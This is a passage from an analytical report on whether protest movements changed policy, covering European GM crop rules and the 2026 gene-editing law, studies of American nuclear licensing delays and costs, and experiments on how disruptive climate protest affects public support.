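Harrison wrote the 2023 study to draw lessons for people protesting against AI, and based it on 70 to 80 hours of reading about GM crops and a survey of six historians who knew the subject. The main finding is that protest was one important cause among several. Trigger events and hostile media coverage changed public opinion, and sympathetic governments with veto power turned that opinion into policy. Harrison gives the supermarket campaign less credit than campaigners might expect, because the first national bans came a year before any chain dropped GM ingredients.

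Six historians is a small panel, and people who have spent years studying a movement may be inclined to think it mattered. Harrison also picked the case partly because the protesters won, so it is a poor guide to how often such protests win. Harrison disclosed having taken part in several AI protests. Most importantly, the scandals, the coverage and the protests all came within about three years, so further reading cannot cleanly separate their effects.

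In a companion piece, Harrison estimated how much protest had changed the probability of various outcomes.

| Outcome | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
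| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British experiment | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Arms treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden dropping its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

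These numbers are one analyst's judgement, and apart from the GM case, each is based on only a few hours of reading. Harrison at first mistakenly treated each outcome as certain once it had happened, then changed the definition after a reader objected. The ranges may still be a bit high because of that mistake.

Even taken at face value, the GM estimate is more modest than it looks. If protest raised the chance of a moratorium by 40 points, the chance might have risen from 45% to 85%, which would mean Europe had nearly even odds of a moratorium without any protest. That seems plausible given the beef scandal. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the figures. Harrison gives protest the most credit where a government or university had little to lose by backing down and soon did, and the least where diplomats, scientists or strategists were pushing for the same outcome.

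### How good the rules were

*A Decade of EU-Funded GMO Research* (2010) covered more than 130 projects and concluded that GM plants were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. For *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies and found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were less safe to eat than non-GM foods, but it also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers.

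Despite these reviews, testing is still useful because it can catch real hazards. In the 1990s a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans, then dropped the project after tests showed that people allergic to the nuts would react to the beans. But the EU's rules are poorly aimed at hazards, because they apply based on how a breeder made the plant. A breeder who bombards seeds with radiation until a useful mutation turns up can sell the result without a GMO approval, even if the plant tolerates weedkiller and carries the same risk of resistant weeds as a GM one.

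They also do poorly on proportion. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024) report in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, a review favourable to the technology, that an EU approval often costs several tens of millions of euros, on top of the tests that any new variety has to pass. The record on keeping benefits is mixed, because Europe imports GM feed but grows almost no GM crops. The rules are meant to change with the evidence, since approvals expire and companies have to monitor their crops, but governments that had promised voters to keep GM crops out had little reason to look at new data.

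The movement is only partly to blame for this. The 1990 law treated GM plants as a special category six years before the public took much notice. The later campaigns brought about the halt and the tighter rules of 2001 and 2003, and made it politically risky to try to loosen those rules.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The WTO's panel ruled in 2006 that there had been a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, that it had caused undue delay, and that bans by six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel expressly did not consider whether GM food is safe, though people sometimes cite the ruling as a finding that it is. The ruling also had little effect on what European farmers grew, because it dealt with whether officials followed their own procedures, and a government can follow those promptly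 and still vote against a crop.

### The gene-editing law of 2026

Newer methods such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot, often without adding genes from another species. A French farmers' union and other campaigners brought a case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2018 that plants made this way fell under the GMO rules. Whether a small mutation needed expensive GMO approval then depended on how the breeder had produced it, even when no laboratory test could tell the resulting plants apart.

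The Commission proposed a separate law in July 2023. Governments and the Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2025. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes the deal as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics rather than by how breeders made them. The EU adopted the law on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and gene-edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until then. The Commission still has to write the detailed procedures.

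The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the two legal categories for these plants. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the plant is exempt from most GMO rules. Seed bags must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties, but food made from them needs no label. Plants with larger changes go into category 2. They still need a risk assessment, an approval and a label, and national governments can ban their cultivation. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide can't enter category 1, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

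This rule is clearly better aimed than the old one and gives up fewer benefits, but it still has odd features. Adami (2026), in *Neue Gentechnik-Regeln in der EU*, finds it paradoxical that edited plants count as indistinguishable from conventional ones only if they have no more than 20 changes. Any such cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, though a quick regulatory test needs one. The bigger failing is the delay. Even if nothing else holds up the law, the EU will have taken ten years to fix a problem that was obvious on the day of the 2018 ruling.

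Two court challenges might also delay the law. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that both became public in September 2026. The Slovak government brought one after more than 300 organisations, experts and public figures urged it to, and a German association of organic plant breeders brought the other with several allies. The German plaintiffs' lawyer, quoted in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, concedes that even getting a hearing will be difficult. Slovakia's case is the more serious threat because member states have an automatic right to challenge EU laws. Neither case suspends the law while the judges consider it.

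The GM-free industry also supports the challengers. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, which represents Austria's GM-free food sector, welcomes the Slovak case in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) and complains of large hurdles for businesses that want to stay GM-free. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an organic farmers' association, wants Austria, which voted against the law, to join the case. These groups may well be sincere, but they would also lose customers if GM-free food became hard to guarantee.

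### Corporate control, weedkillers and choice

Most of the critics' case survives the finding that GM food is safe to eat, since much of it was never about that.

Opponents of GM crops object first to corporate power. Three companies, Monsanto, Syngenta and Aventis, held about half of the GM seed market in the late 1990s. Patents let such companies stop farmers from replanting what they harvest, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in 2013 when an Indiana farmer lost to Monsanto. Strict regulation may add to this power. Regnault-Roger and colleagues argue that only large multinationals can afford an EU approval. If so, the movement backfired by one of its own standards. But this argument has limits, because the American seed market is also concentrated, under much lighter rules.

 

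Patents are also not unique to GM crops, so a law against GM crops addresses them only indirectly. Parliament originally wanted the 2026 law to ban patents on these plants, which was the remedy that best fitted the critics' complaint. The final version instead has a voluntary code of conduct, a duty to declare patents and a promise to study the matter.

Whether GM crops increase pesticide use depends on the crop. *Genetically engineered crops and pesticide use in U.S. maize and soybeans* (Perry, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2016) compared American farmers who used GM seed with those who did not. Farmers growing weedkiller-tolerant soybeans used 28% more weedkiller, while those growing insect-resistant maize used about 11% less insecticide. After the researchers weighted the chemicals by environmental impact, the difference for soybeans roughly disappeared. Critics can fairly answer that resistant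 weeds get worse with time. That is a reason to regulate weedkiller-tolerant crops strictly, as the 2026 law does, but it gives little reason to be strict about a blight-resistant potato.

The German challengers also complain about a loss of choice, because shoppers will have no way to tell which foods come from category 1 plants, and pollen and stray seed will spread these plants into other farmers' crops. People may want to avoid a product for reasons other than safety, and a label lets them do so without taking it away from anyone else. Food companies have usually replied that a compulsory label looks like a warning and would frighten people.

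Vermont unintentionally tested that reply in July 2016, when it became the first American state to enforce a GM label. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) found that opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. Perhaps people worry less about something they can avoid. The evidence comes from one small state, and Congress preempted its law within weeks by passing a weaker national one, although many labelled products were already on the shelves. Still, the companies had predicted the opposite result. Europe's label could hardly have had the same effect, because European companies mostly changed their recipes to avoid printing it, so shoppers rarely saw it.

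### Africa and Asia

Europeans gave up little that they could notice by refusing GM crops. The stakes were higher in poorer countries, where governments were watching Europe.

In 2002, drought left well over two million Zambians short of food, and the United States offered maize, some of it GM. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it and called it poison. His government sent scientists abroad to investigate and then confirmed the refusal. Some of its worries were reasonable. Zambians eat far more maize than Americans do, and farmers might have planted the kernels, which could have endangered exports to Europe. But milled maize can't be planted, and Zambia refused that too, although several of its neighbours accepted it. Relief agencies found other food, and the country seems to have escaped the mass famine that many feared. American officials blamed Europe. Fear of losing European markets was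 certainly a factor, but Zambia's leaders made the decision, and European officials had said that the maize was safe.

Kenya banned GM imports in November 2012, two months after a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats that had eaten GM maize. The journal retracted the paper a year later because there were too few rats to support its conclusions. Kenya kept the ban for almost nine more years, a clear failure to change with the evidence. President William Ruto's cabinet lifted it in October 2022, during a severe drought, and opponents including the Kenyan Peasants League went to court. Judges dismissed the main challenges, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal again stopped imports and planting until it could decide an appeal.

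Asian governments have disagreed about GM crops, sometimes about the same one. India's regulator cleared an insect-resistant aubergine in 2009, but the environment minister blocked it the next year after a series of heated public meetings. Bangladesh approved it in 2013, and its farmers now grow it. Indian farmers do plant GM cotton almost everywhere cotton is grown. Its fibre is not eaten, and it reached them in 2002, before the opposition was at its strongest.

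Golden Rice is the hardest case for the movement because the usual objections about profit and useless products don't fit it well. Scientists engineered it to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children. The rice was meant for poor consumers, and its inventors arranged for small farmers to grow it without paying royalties. Protesters nonetheless destroyed a trial field in the Philippines in 2013. The Philippine government approved the rice for eating in 2019 and for planting in 2021. In April 2024, after a petition from Greenpeace, the farmers' group MASIPAG and others, the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit, along with one for an insect-resistant aubergine. The judges relied on the precautionary principle and said that scientists still disagreed about safety.

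Activists did not cause the whole delay. The first version of the rice, from 2000, made too little beta-carotene, and a later version yielded poorly in trials, so breeders had to start again with another. Some of the delay would therefore have happened anyway, which affects any estimate of the lives lost. The delay since 2021 is harder to excuse on technical grounds. In October 2026, *The Future of Food and Law II*, from ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops, still described court rulings as crucial to whether such crops could go ahead in the Philippines.

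## Statistical studies of nuclear protest, licensing and cost

American utilities planned 237 nuclear reactors from 1953 onwards and cancelled 108 of them, according to *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019). With that many reactors, and a public file on each, researchers can compare those that met fierce opposition with those that met little, which they cannot do with a single European moratorium. Researchers have mostly studied whether protest slowed nuclear power, and less often whether it made reactors safer.

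### Protest and policy, year by year

A simple test is whether nuclear policy changed after years with a lot of protest. Giugni tried this on American data for 1975 to 1995, counting protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* but excluding lawsuits, lobbying and public statements. Giugni measured policy by the share of the country's electricity that came from reactors and by the number of construction permits.

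Neither growth in nuclear output nor the number of permits fell after high-protest years by more than chance could explain, and public opposition to new plants didn't rise. Giugni also multiplied the number of protests by the share of people who opposed new plants. Nuclear output tended to grow more slowly after years when both were high, but this link was significant only at the 10% level, and there was still no significant link with permits.

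This is weak evidence both for a joint effect of protest and opinion and for the claim that protest alone did nothing. The joint result rests on sixteen yearly observations with no controls for cost or electricity demand. A reactor took about a decade to plan and build, so protest in one year could hardly change nuclear output the next. Protest also peaked in 1979, when utilities had almost stopped applying for permits and there was little left to prevent. The protest count leaves out hearings and lawsuits, where American opponents did much of their work.

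Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, reanalysed the data for three countries using qualitative comparative analysis. They coded each period yes or no for heavy protest, a hostile public and allies in parliament, then looked for combinations that preceded a change in policy. Policy changed after only two of the eight periods for nuclear power. Italy had heavy protest and a hostile public in 1986 but few parliamentary allies, and a referendum the next year led to a moratorium. Switzerland had little protest in 1988–89 but had a hostile public and parliamentary allies, and its voters approved a ten-year moratorium in 1990.

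Giugni and Yamasaki take this as support for the joint-effect model, since protest was never sufficient by itself. But their coding fits that model awkwardly, because Switzerland and the United States both had heavy protest, a hostile public and allies in 1977–79, and neither changed its policy. The method is also very sensitive to small differences. Swiss opposition of 52% counted as hostile, while Italian opposition of 48% a few years later did not. The two countries that did change course did so soon after the Chernobyl disaster, and both had a hostile public and a referendum, so the chance to vote may have mattered more than protest.

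### Why similar movements had different results

The best-known comparison of countries, *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt 1986), covers the anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. It attributes their different outcomes to two features of the state: how easily outsiders can take part in policymaking through parties, courts or hearings, and how well the government can carry out its decisions.

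| | Government carries out its policy easily | Government struggles to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Open to outsiders | Sweden | United States |
| Closed to outsiders | France | West Germany |

On this theory, opponents in open systems lobby, petition and sue, while opponents in closed ones are more likely to occupy sites and fight the police. Whether they can obstruct a programme depends more on the second feature. The French government kept building through years of large demonstrations. In West Germany, where states and courts had independent power, opponents could delay plants even though the national government wanted them. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* likewise attributes delays in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden to official channels open to the public, and says protest was just as widespread in France.

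The theory is plausible, but it places four countries in four categories, so almost any other difference between them would fit as well. France, for example, also had a state-owned utility and very little coal or oil. Rucht compared three of the same countries in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* and thought the concept too simple.

Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, examined the eighteen countries mentioned earlier and found that public opinion and divisions among the elite also mattered. He thinks earlier scholars overrated political institutions because they regularly left out these factors. He says they also overlooked that campaigners in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway only had to stop a first reactor, and that a government gives up a plan more readily than plants it has already paid for. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes that neither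 a critical public nor sizeable protest is enough to change policy.

### Who delayed the licences

Opponents of nuclear power slowed the whole American industry most clearly through a lawsuit. In 1971, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission had to study environmental effects itself instead of relying on the utility's reports. Licensing stopped for about eighteen months. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, calculates that construction permit reviews averaged 14 months if they ended before the ruling and 40 months if they were under way at the time. Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling can't explain the whole increase.

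Supporters of nuclear power often accused intervenors of using legal manoeuvres to drag out individual cases. Linda Cohen tested this accusation in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), using 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. She read the licensing boards' decisions, sorted the intervenors' objections into six kinds and estimated how many months were associated with each kind, comparing applications from the same year.

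| Objection | Extra months of review |
|---|---|
| Accidents and emergency systems | 11.2 |
| Quality control, evacuation and security | 7.1 |
| Form of the environmental review | 6.4 |
| Radiation in normal operation | No clear effect |
| Technical environmental questions | No clear effect |
| Procedure | No clear effect |

Well-funded intervenors raised procedural objections in 94% of the cases they contested, but these objections had no clear effect on the length of reviews. This suggests that manoeuvring did not cause the delays. Objections about accidents had the largest effect, even though the boards rejected or set aside every one. The boards could have excluded these questions at the start but often allowed discussion of them. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulator's own uncertainty about reactor safety, and that streamlining the process might therefore be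 dangerous.

Some licensing delays had nothing to do with safety or opponents. No private group contested the Tennessee Valley Authority's application for its Hartsville plants, but the permit still took 32 months. Government auditors considered roughly seven of those months unnecessary. For instance, the regulator took 33 days to get a short routine notice printed. The application for Forked River in New Jersey was also uncontested, but assembling a licensing board alone took 26 months.

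Cohen's results are good evidence against the claim that legal tricks slowed licensing. They are weaker evidence that intervenors didn't matter, because intervenors raised the accident questions. Her figures don't show whether regulators were already worried or became worried because an intervenor asked. They also compare plants within the same year, so they miss most of the effect of one case on all the others. Hartsville, for example, lost about three months to a court ruling that opponents had won elsewhere.

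Benson studied the later stage, the operating licence. He measured opposition by the number of documents the state government filed in each case. This isn't the same as protest, but he argues that states intervened mostly to oppose. Across 122 cases, one standard deviation more documents was associated with a 9% longer wait for the licence, comparing applications from the same year. This estimate is just short of significant at the 5% level. For applications from 1975 onwards the estimate rises to 31%, though from only 43 cases. After Calvert Cliffs, liberal states intervened much more than conservative ones.

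A 9% longer wait is small compared with the overall rise in licensing times. The average wait for an operating licence rose from 21 months before Calvert Cliffs to 82 months for applications filed after it, an increase of about 60 months, while 9% of 82 months is just over seven. Amendments to the plant's safety report had a much stronger association with delay, with a 29% longer wait for each standard deviation increase. This fits Cohen's view that technical questions took up most of the time, although a long review also gives a utility more time to file amendments.

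Opponents seem to have lengthened individual cases by months, and to have lengthened all cases through a few court rulings and general safety questions. The second effect was probably larger, but it is harder to measure statistically.

### Cancelled plants and further protest

Piazza and Perretti found that anti-nuclear protest tended to increase after utilities cancelled reactors. They used newspaper reports from 1960 to 1995 to study American counties within 100 miles of a proposed reactor. Each cancelled reactor nearby was associated with 27% more anti-nuclear protest, and each completed one with 14% less. Completed reactors were also associated with about 2% more protest about other issues, possibly because some of the defeated campaigners had moved on to new causes.

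Their explanation is that winning encourages activists, while losing makes them doubt that protest works. Alternatively, a strong local movement may both get a plant cancelled and keep protesting. The researchers compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for its earlier protests, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If they are right, a utility that gives in to protesters shouldn't expect its other sites to be free of protest. It would also mean that protests and cancellations can rise together partly because cancellations cause protests, so a simple correlation would overstate how much protests cause cancellations.

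### Why reactors became so expensive

Reactors that American utilities finished in the 1980s cost several times as much, after inflation, as those they had started in the late 1960s. Delay in getting a construction permit explains little of the increase. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each month of delay adds about a third of one per cent to construction costs, and Cohen cites fuller estimates of over two-thirds of one per cent. A year's delay would therefore add roughly 4–8%.

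Changes cost far more once construction had begun. The regulator let utilities start building before they finished the design so that engineers could apply lessons from earlier plants. The regulator was also learning a lot at the time, and by Benson's count it issued 36 new guides on reactor design and construction in 1973 and revised 30 in 1978, though the guides were not binding and some only explained existing rules.

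Suppose a utility plans to build a plant over five years, spending $200 million at the end of each year and paying 10% interest. After the third year, a new rule halts work for a year, and the utility has to spend $100 million at the end of that year to tear out and replace finished pipework. The utility then completes the plant in two more years.

| $ million | No rule change | Rule changes after year 3 |
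|---|---|---|
| Original construction | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rework | 0 | 100 |
| Interest by completion | 221 | 322 |
| Total | 1,221 | 1,422 |

The rule adds $201 million, twice the cost of the rework, because the utility pays an extra year of interest on everything it has already spent. If it had known about the rule before it started, it would have paid only for the better pipework. At a 5% interest rate the same rule would add $145 million, so rule changes around 1980, when interest rates were high, raised costs more than they would have a decade earlier.

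Researchers disagree about how much of the total cost increase to blame on regulation. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues analyzed cost accounts in 2020 and found that over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. They attributed only part of the later growth in the cost of containment buildings to safety rules. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because safety rules can also raise soft costs by adding inspectors and paperwork and leaving more workers idle. Cost accounts can show that supervision became more expensive without showing whether regulation was the cause.

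Utilities also made it harder to cut costs by ordering many different designs from different firms. Costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. Economists measure this by the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost each time total construction doubles. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson 2019) collects estimates for nuclear power that range from −38%, meaning that costs rose steeply, to about 6%. The −38% estimate comes from French cost data that later turned out to be too high. Another study implies a learning rate of 10% when the same firm builds the same design again, but American utilities seldom hired the same firm to repeat a design.

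The same paper has some evidence that politics raised the cost of building reactors. Reactors cost more in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. If those states were simply expensive places to build, coal plants should have cost more too. However, coal plants are simpler, and leading environmentalists of the time often preferred them to reactors, so the comparison shows that something about nuclear power in those states was expensive, but not that protest was the cause.

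Costs can rise sharply without much protest. The two newest reactors at Georgia's Vogtle plant received a single licence to build and operate in 2012 and met little mass opposition. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. Here too, the builders had started before the detailed design was complete.

### Accident, protest and cost as causes

Three Mile Island did not end the American boom in reactor orders, because the boom was already over. Cohen's figures for construction permit applications are:

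| Year | Reactors |
|---|---|
| 1973 | 24 |
| 1974 | 40 |
| 1975 | 9 |
| 1976 | 4 |
| 1977 | 1 |

Neither the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 nor mass protest, which only took off in 1976, came early enough to explain the collapse in reactor orders. Economics fits the timing much better. After the 1973 oil embargo, electricity demand stopped following the utilities' forecasts, and a utility that can't predict demand has good reason to avoid a plant that takes ten or twelve years to build. Earlier legal opposition may still have contributed by making those lead times longer.

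For plants that were already under construction, the causes of delay and cancellation are harder to separate. After the Three Mile Island accident, the regulator stopped issuing licences until February 1980 and reconsidered its rules. Utilities then had to finish half-built plants under new requirements, with high interest rates and weak demand. Cancelling one of these plants could be sensible even if nobody had protested. Watts Bar in Tennessee, where the utility had suspended construction, waited longer than almost any other plant for its operating licences, though the state government filed very few documents against it.

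The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is the best American evidence of opponents' power. After Three Mile Island, the regulator required workable emergency plans for the area around each plant. Suffolk County and New York State insisted that nobody could evacuate Long Island and refused to take part in the planning. The utility finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion but never ran it commercially. The county would have had no such rule to use without the accident, but the rule would probably not have stopped the plant without the opposition, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

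For the United States, I would tentatively rank economics as the main cause of the fall in new orders, and give opponents and the accident more weight in the fate of particular plants. The order is different in Italy, where Chernobyl and a referendum stopped a programme that the major parties had supported.

### Whether reactors became safer

Benson also checked whether longer reviews led to safer plants. American utilities must report certain safety problems to the regulator, such as unplanned shutdowns and failed backup systems. He counted these reports for 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. A 1% longer wait for the operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reports, after adjusting for the reactor's age and size, its builders' experience and other factors. On that basis, the almost fourfold rise in the average wait after Calvert Cliffs would correspond to 42% fewer reports.

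This is the best statistical evidence that strict licensing did some good, but few of the reported events were serious. The regulator also timed its final decision to coincide with the end of construction, so a long review may partly reflect slow construction. The result holds when Benson adjusts for construction time and cost, though he doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect.

Benson's other result is less favorable to the movement, because reactors that state governments had fought harder were no safer than the rest. He suspects that the states cared mainly about location and evacuation and added technical objections later. It's also possible that they fought the more dangerous designs and brought their safety up to the average, which would produce the same result. Still, the kind of delay he can trace to state opposition is not the kind that was associated with fewer reports.

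Data on working reactors can't show the benefit of blocking a plant on a bad site. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 7* (Davis 2019) reprints the Atomic Energy Commission's 1973 draft history of the early opposition. In the early 1960s a utility applied to build a large reactor in Queens, New York, but withdrew the application after residents objected. David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the commission, had said he would not dream of living there if the company built it. Los Angeles proposed another reactor near Malibu, where opponents raised the danger of earthquakes, and the commission decided it did not know enough to approve the site. Keeping reactors out of city centres and off doubtful ground looks like good regulation even if neither plant would have had an accident.

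Critics also exposed weaknesses in the regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1972 the Union of Concerned Scientists and others forced long public hearings on emergency cooling, which is meant to prevent a meltdown when normal cooling fails. The commission tightened its standards and applied them to existing reactors as well. The hearings also brought out accusations that it had silenced doubters on its staff. This helped persuade Congress to replace it with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which, unlike its predecessor, did not have to promote nuclear power.

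The largest improvements in how people ran reactors came after the Three Mile Island accident, in which a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Utilities then trained operators on simulators of their own control rooms and redesigned confusing instruments. The regulator stationed inspectors at the plants. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff visit each plant and grade it. The institute is independent of any single utility but not of the industry, which funds it.

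These changes came about mostly because of the accident. Protesters had warned of meltdowns, but few had asked for better simulators. In one case, opposition did lead fairly directly to more oversight. A dispute over who should pay for California's Diablo Canyon plant ended in a 1988 settlement that critics thought would reward the utility for cutting corners, so the state created a committee of outside experts to monitor the plant's safety. The committee can investigate and hold public meetings but can't give orders.

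Safety kept improving long after the big demonstrations had ended. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than it had in 1984. The time taken to license the reactor can't explain that drop, because licensing was already over. Learning and better management seem more likely explanations, and reactors that moved from regulated utilities to competitive companies filed about a sixth fewer reports.

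### Governments reverse course

American politicians of both parties now want faster licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The commission's staff completed the safety review for a new type of reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, in about 18 months instead of the 27 originally planned.

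A deadline should do little harm if long reviews consisted mostly of waiting for notices and licensing boards. But if Linda Cohen was right that they consisted mostly of unanswered safety questions, a deadline would make the regulator either answer those questions faster or stop asking them. Taken at face value, Benson's estimate implies that halving the review for an operating licence would be associated with about 32% more safety reports. I wouldn't rely on that number for new designs under a different licensing system, but it is a reason to keep counting the reports. Faster licensing also won't fix the problem at Vogtle, where reactors took more than a decade after licensing to produce electricity.

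There are also efforts to keep old plants running or restart them. In 2022 California's legislature voted to let Diablo Canyon run until 2030, five years past its planned closure. In 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island announced plans to restart it.

Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima and has restarted them slowly. In February 2025 the government dropped its goal of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric, which owned the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. That August the Swiss government proposed allowing new plants again, which would reverse a ban voters approved in 2017.

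Taiwan closed its last working reactor in May 2025. In a referendum three months later, about three-quarters of voters supported restarting it if the regulator found it safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2026, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called his country's exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake. His government has not reopened any plants, and their owners are dismantling them.

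## Experiments and field studies of climate protest

Nuclear records can show that protest and delay tended to go together, but not how a protest affected the people who heard about it. Experiments can measure that effect, and many recent ones concern climate protest. Other studies have used surveys and election results to follow real campaigns.

### How disruptive tactics affect support

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which 3,399 Americans learned about activists behaving more or less extremely. "Extreme" meant harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its central cause less.

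Activists lost support even among people who sympathized with their cause. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, conservatives turned against anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals turned against protesters who stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event. Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, quotes Feinberg as saying that extreme anti-Trump protests made people more willing to support Trump.

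People seemed to judge the extreme tactics immoral, feel less connected to the activists and then identify less with the movement. But these tactics also get a movement noticed, which creates a dilemma. Few activists seem to expect to lose support. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they thought doing so would win popular support.

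The six experiments measured only the loss of support and relied on earlier research for the gain in attention. Clara Vandeweerdt measured both, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025). Some participants first read a news article about activists who had blocked a Danish motorway or interrupted a televised snooker match in Britain. They were 10–19% more likely than the others to name climate change as a major issue. But those who read about the motorway blockade, a protest against new motorways, became more favourable to building them. Their general concern about climate change stayed the same.

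Researchers disagree about whether disruption also harms the wider cause. The largest of these experiments, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, covered 8,001 French citizens. They read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, while a control group read about no protest. Extreme actions reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and support fell further as the actions became more extreme.

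In Germany, however, Joly and two colleagues found that people disliked mass obstruction but did not become significantly less supportive of the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports similar results for 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Sample size may explain part of the difference, since a study of 511 people can easily miss a small loss of support that a study of 8,001 would detect.

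*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) reports preliminary results from a more realistic trial. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest published over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring the most widely read. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. The share naming the environment as a top problem rose by 13% from 13%. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3% from 47%, but the share who considered themselves environmentalists fell by 5% from 54%.

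These are probably percentage points. A relative rise of 13% would take the first figure from 13% to under 15%, too small a change for this sample to detect. Even a three-point rise in policy support is near the limit of what it can detect, so the trial is weak evidence that disruption helps the cause, though it is better evidence against a large loss. Across all these studies, activists almost always lose support, while the effect on support for climate policy is small and could be positive or negative.

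### When radicals help moderates

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how extreme tactics affect other groups in the same movement. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. In one version, the group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. In another, it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held ordinary demonstrations. In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about two climate groups. The first group either marched or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

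| | First group peaceful | First group radical |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the first group (7-point scale) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: support for the moderate second group (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support for the moderate second group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate second group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

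This is a small positive radical flank effect. Support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's aims, such as better farm conditions or an end to eating animals. Radical aims made little difference to support for the moderates, so the effect came from tactics. It did not depend on whether people were Democrats or Republicans, although Americans were already divided by party on climate policy.

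Both results can be true because they concern different groups. Activists who use radical tactics lose support, while moderate groups look more reasonable by comparison. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. The movement could still benefit overall if the moderates are the ones who meet ministers and draft bills, and the radicals never relied on being popular. The studies do conflict on whether radical tactics harm the cause itself. Feinberg and his colleagues usually found some harm, whereas Simpson and colleagues found no change in support for climate policy.

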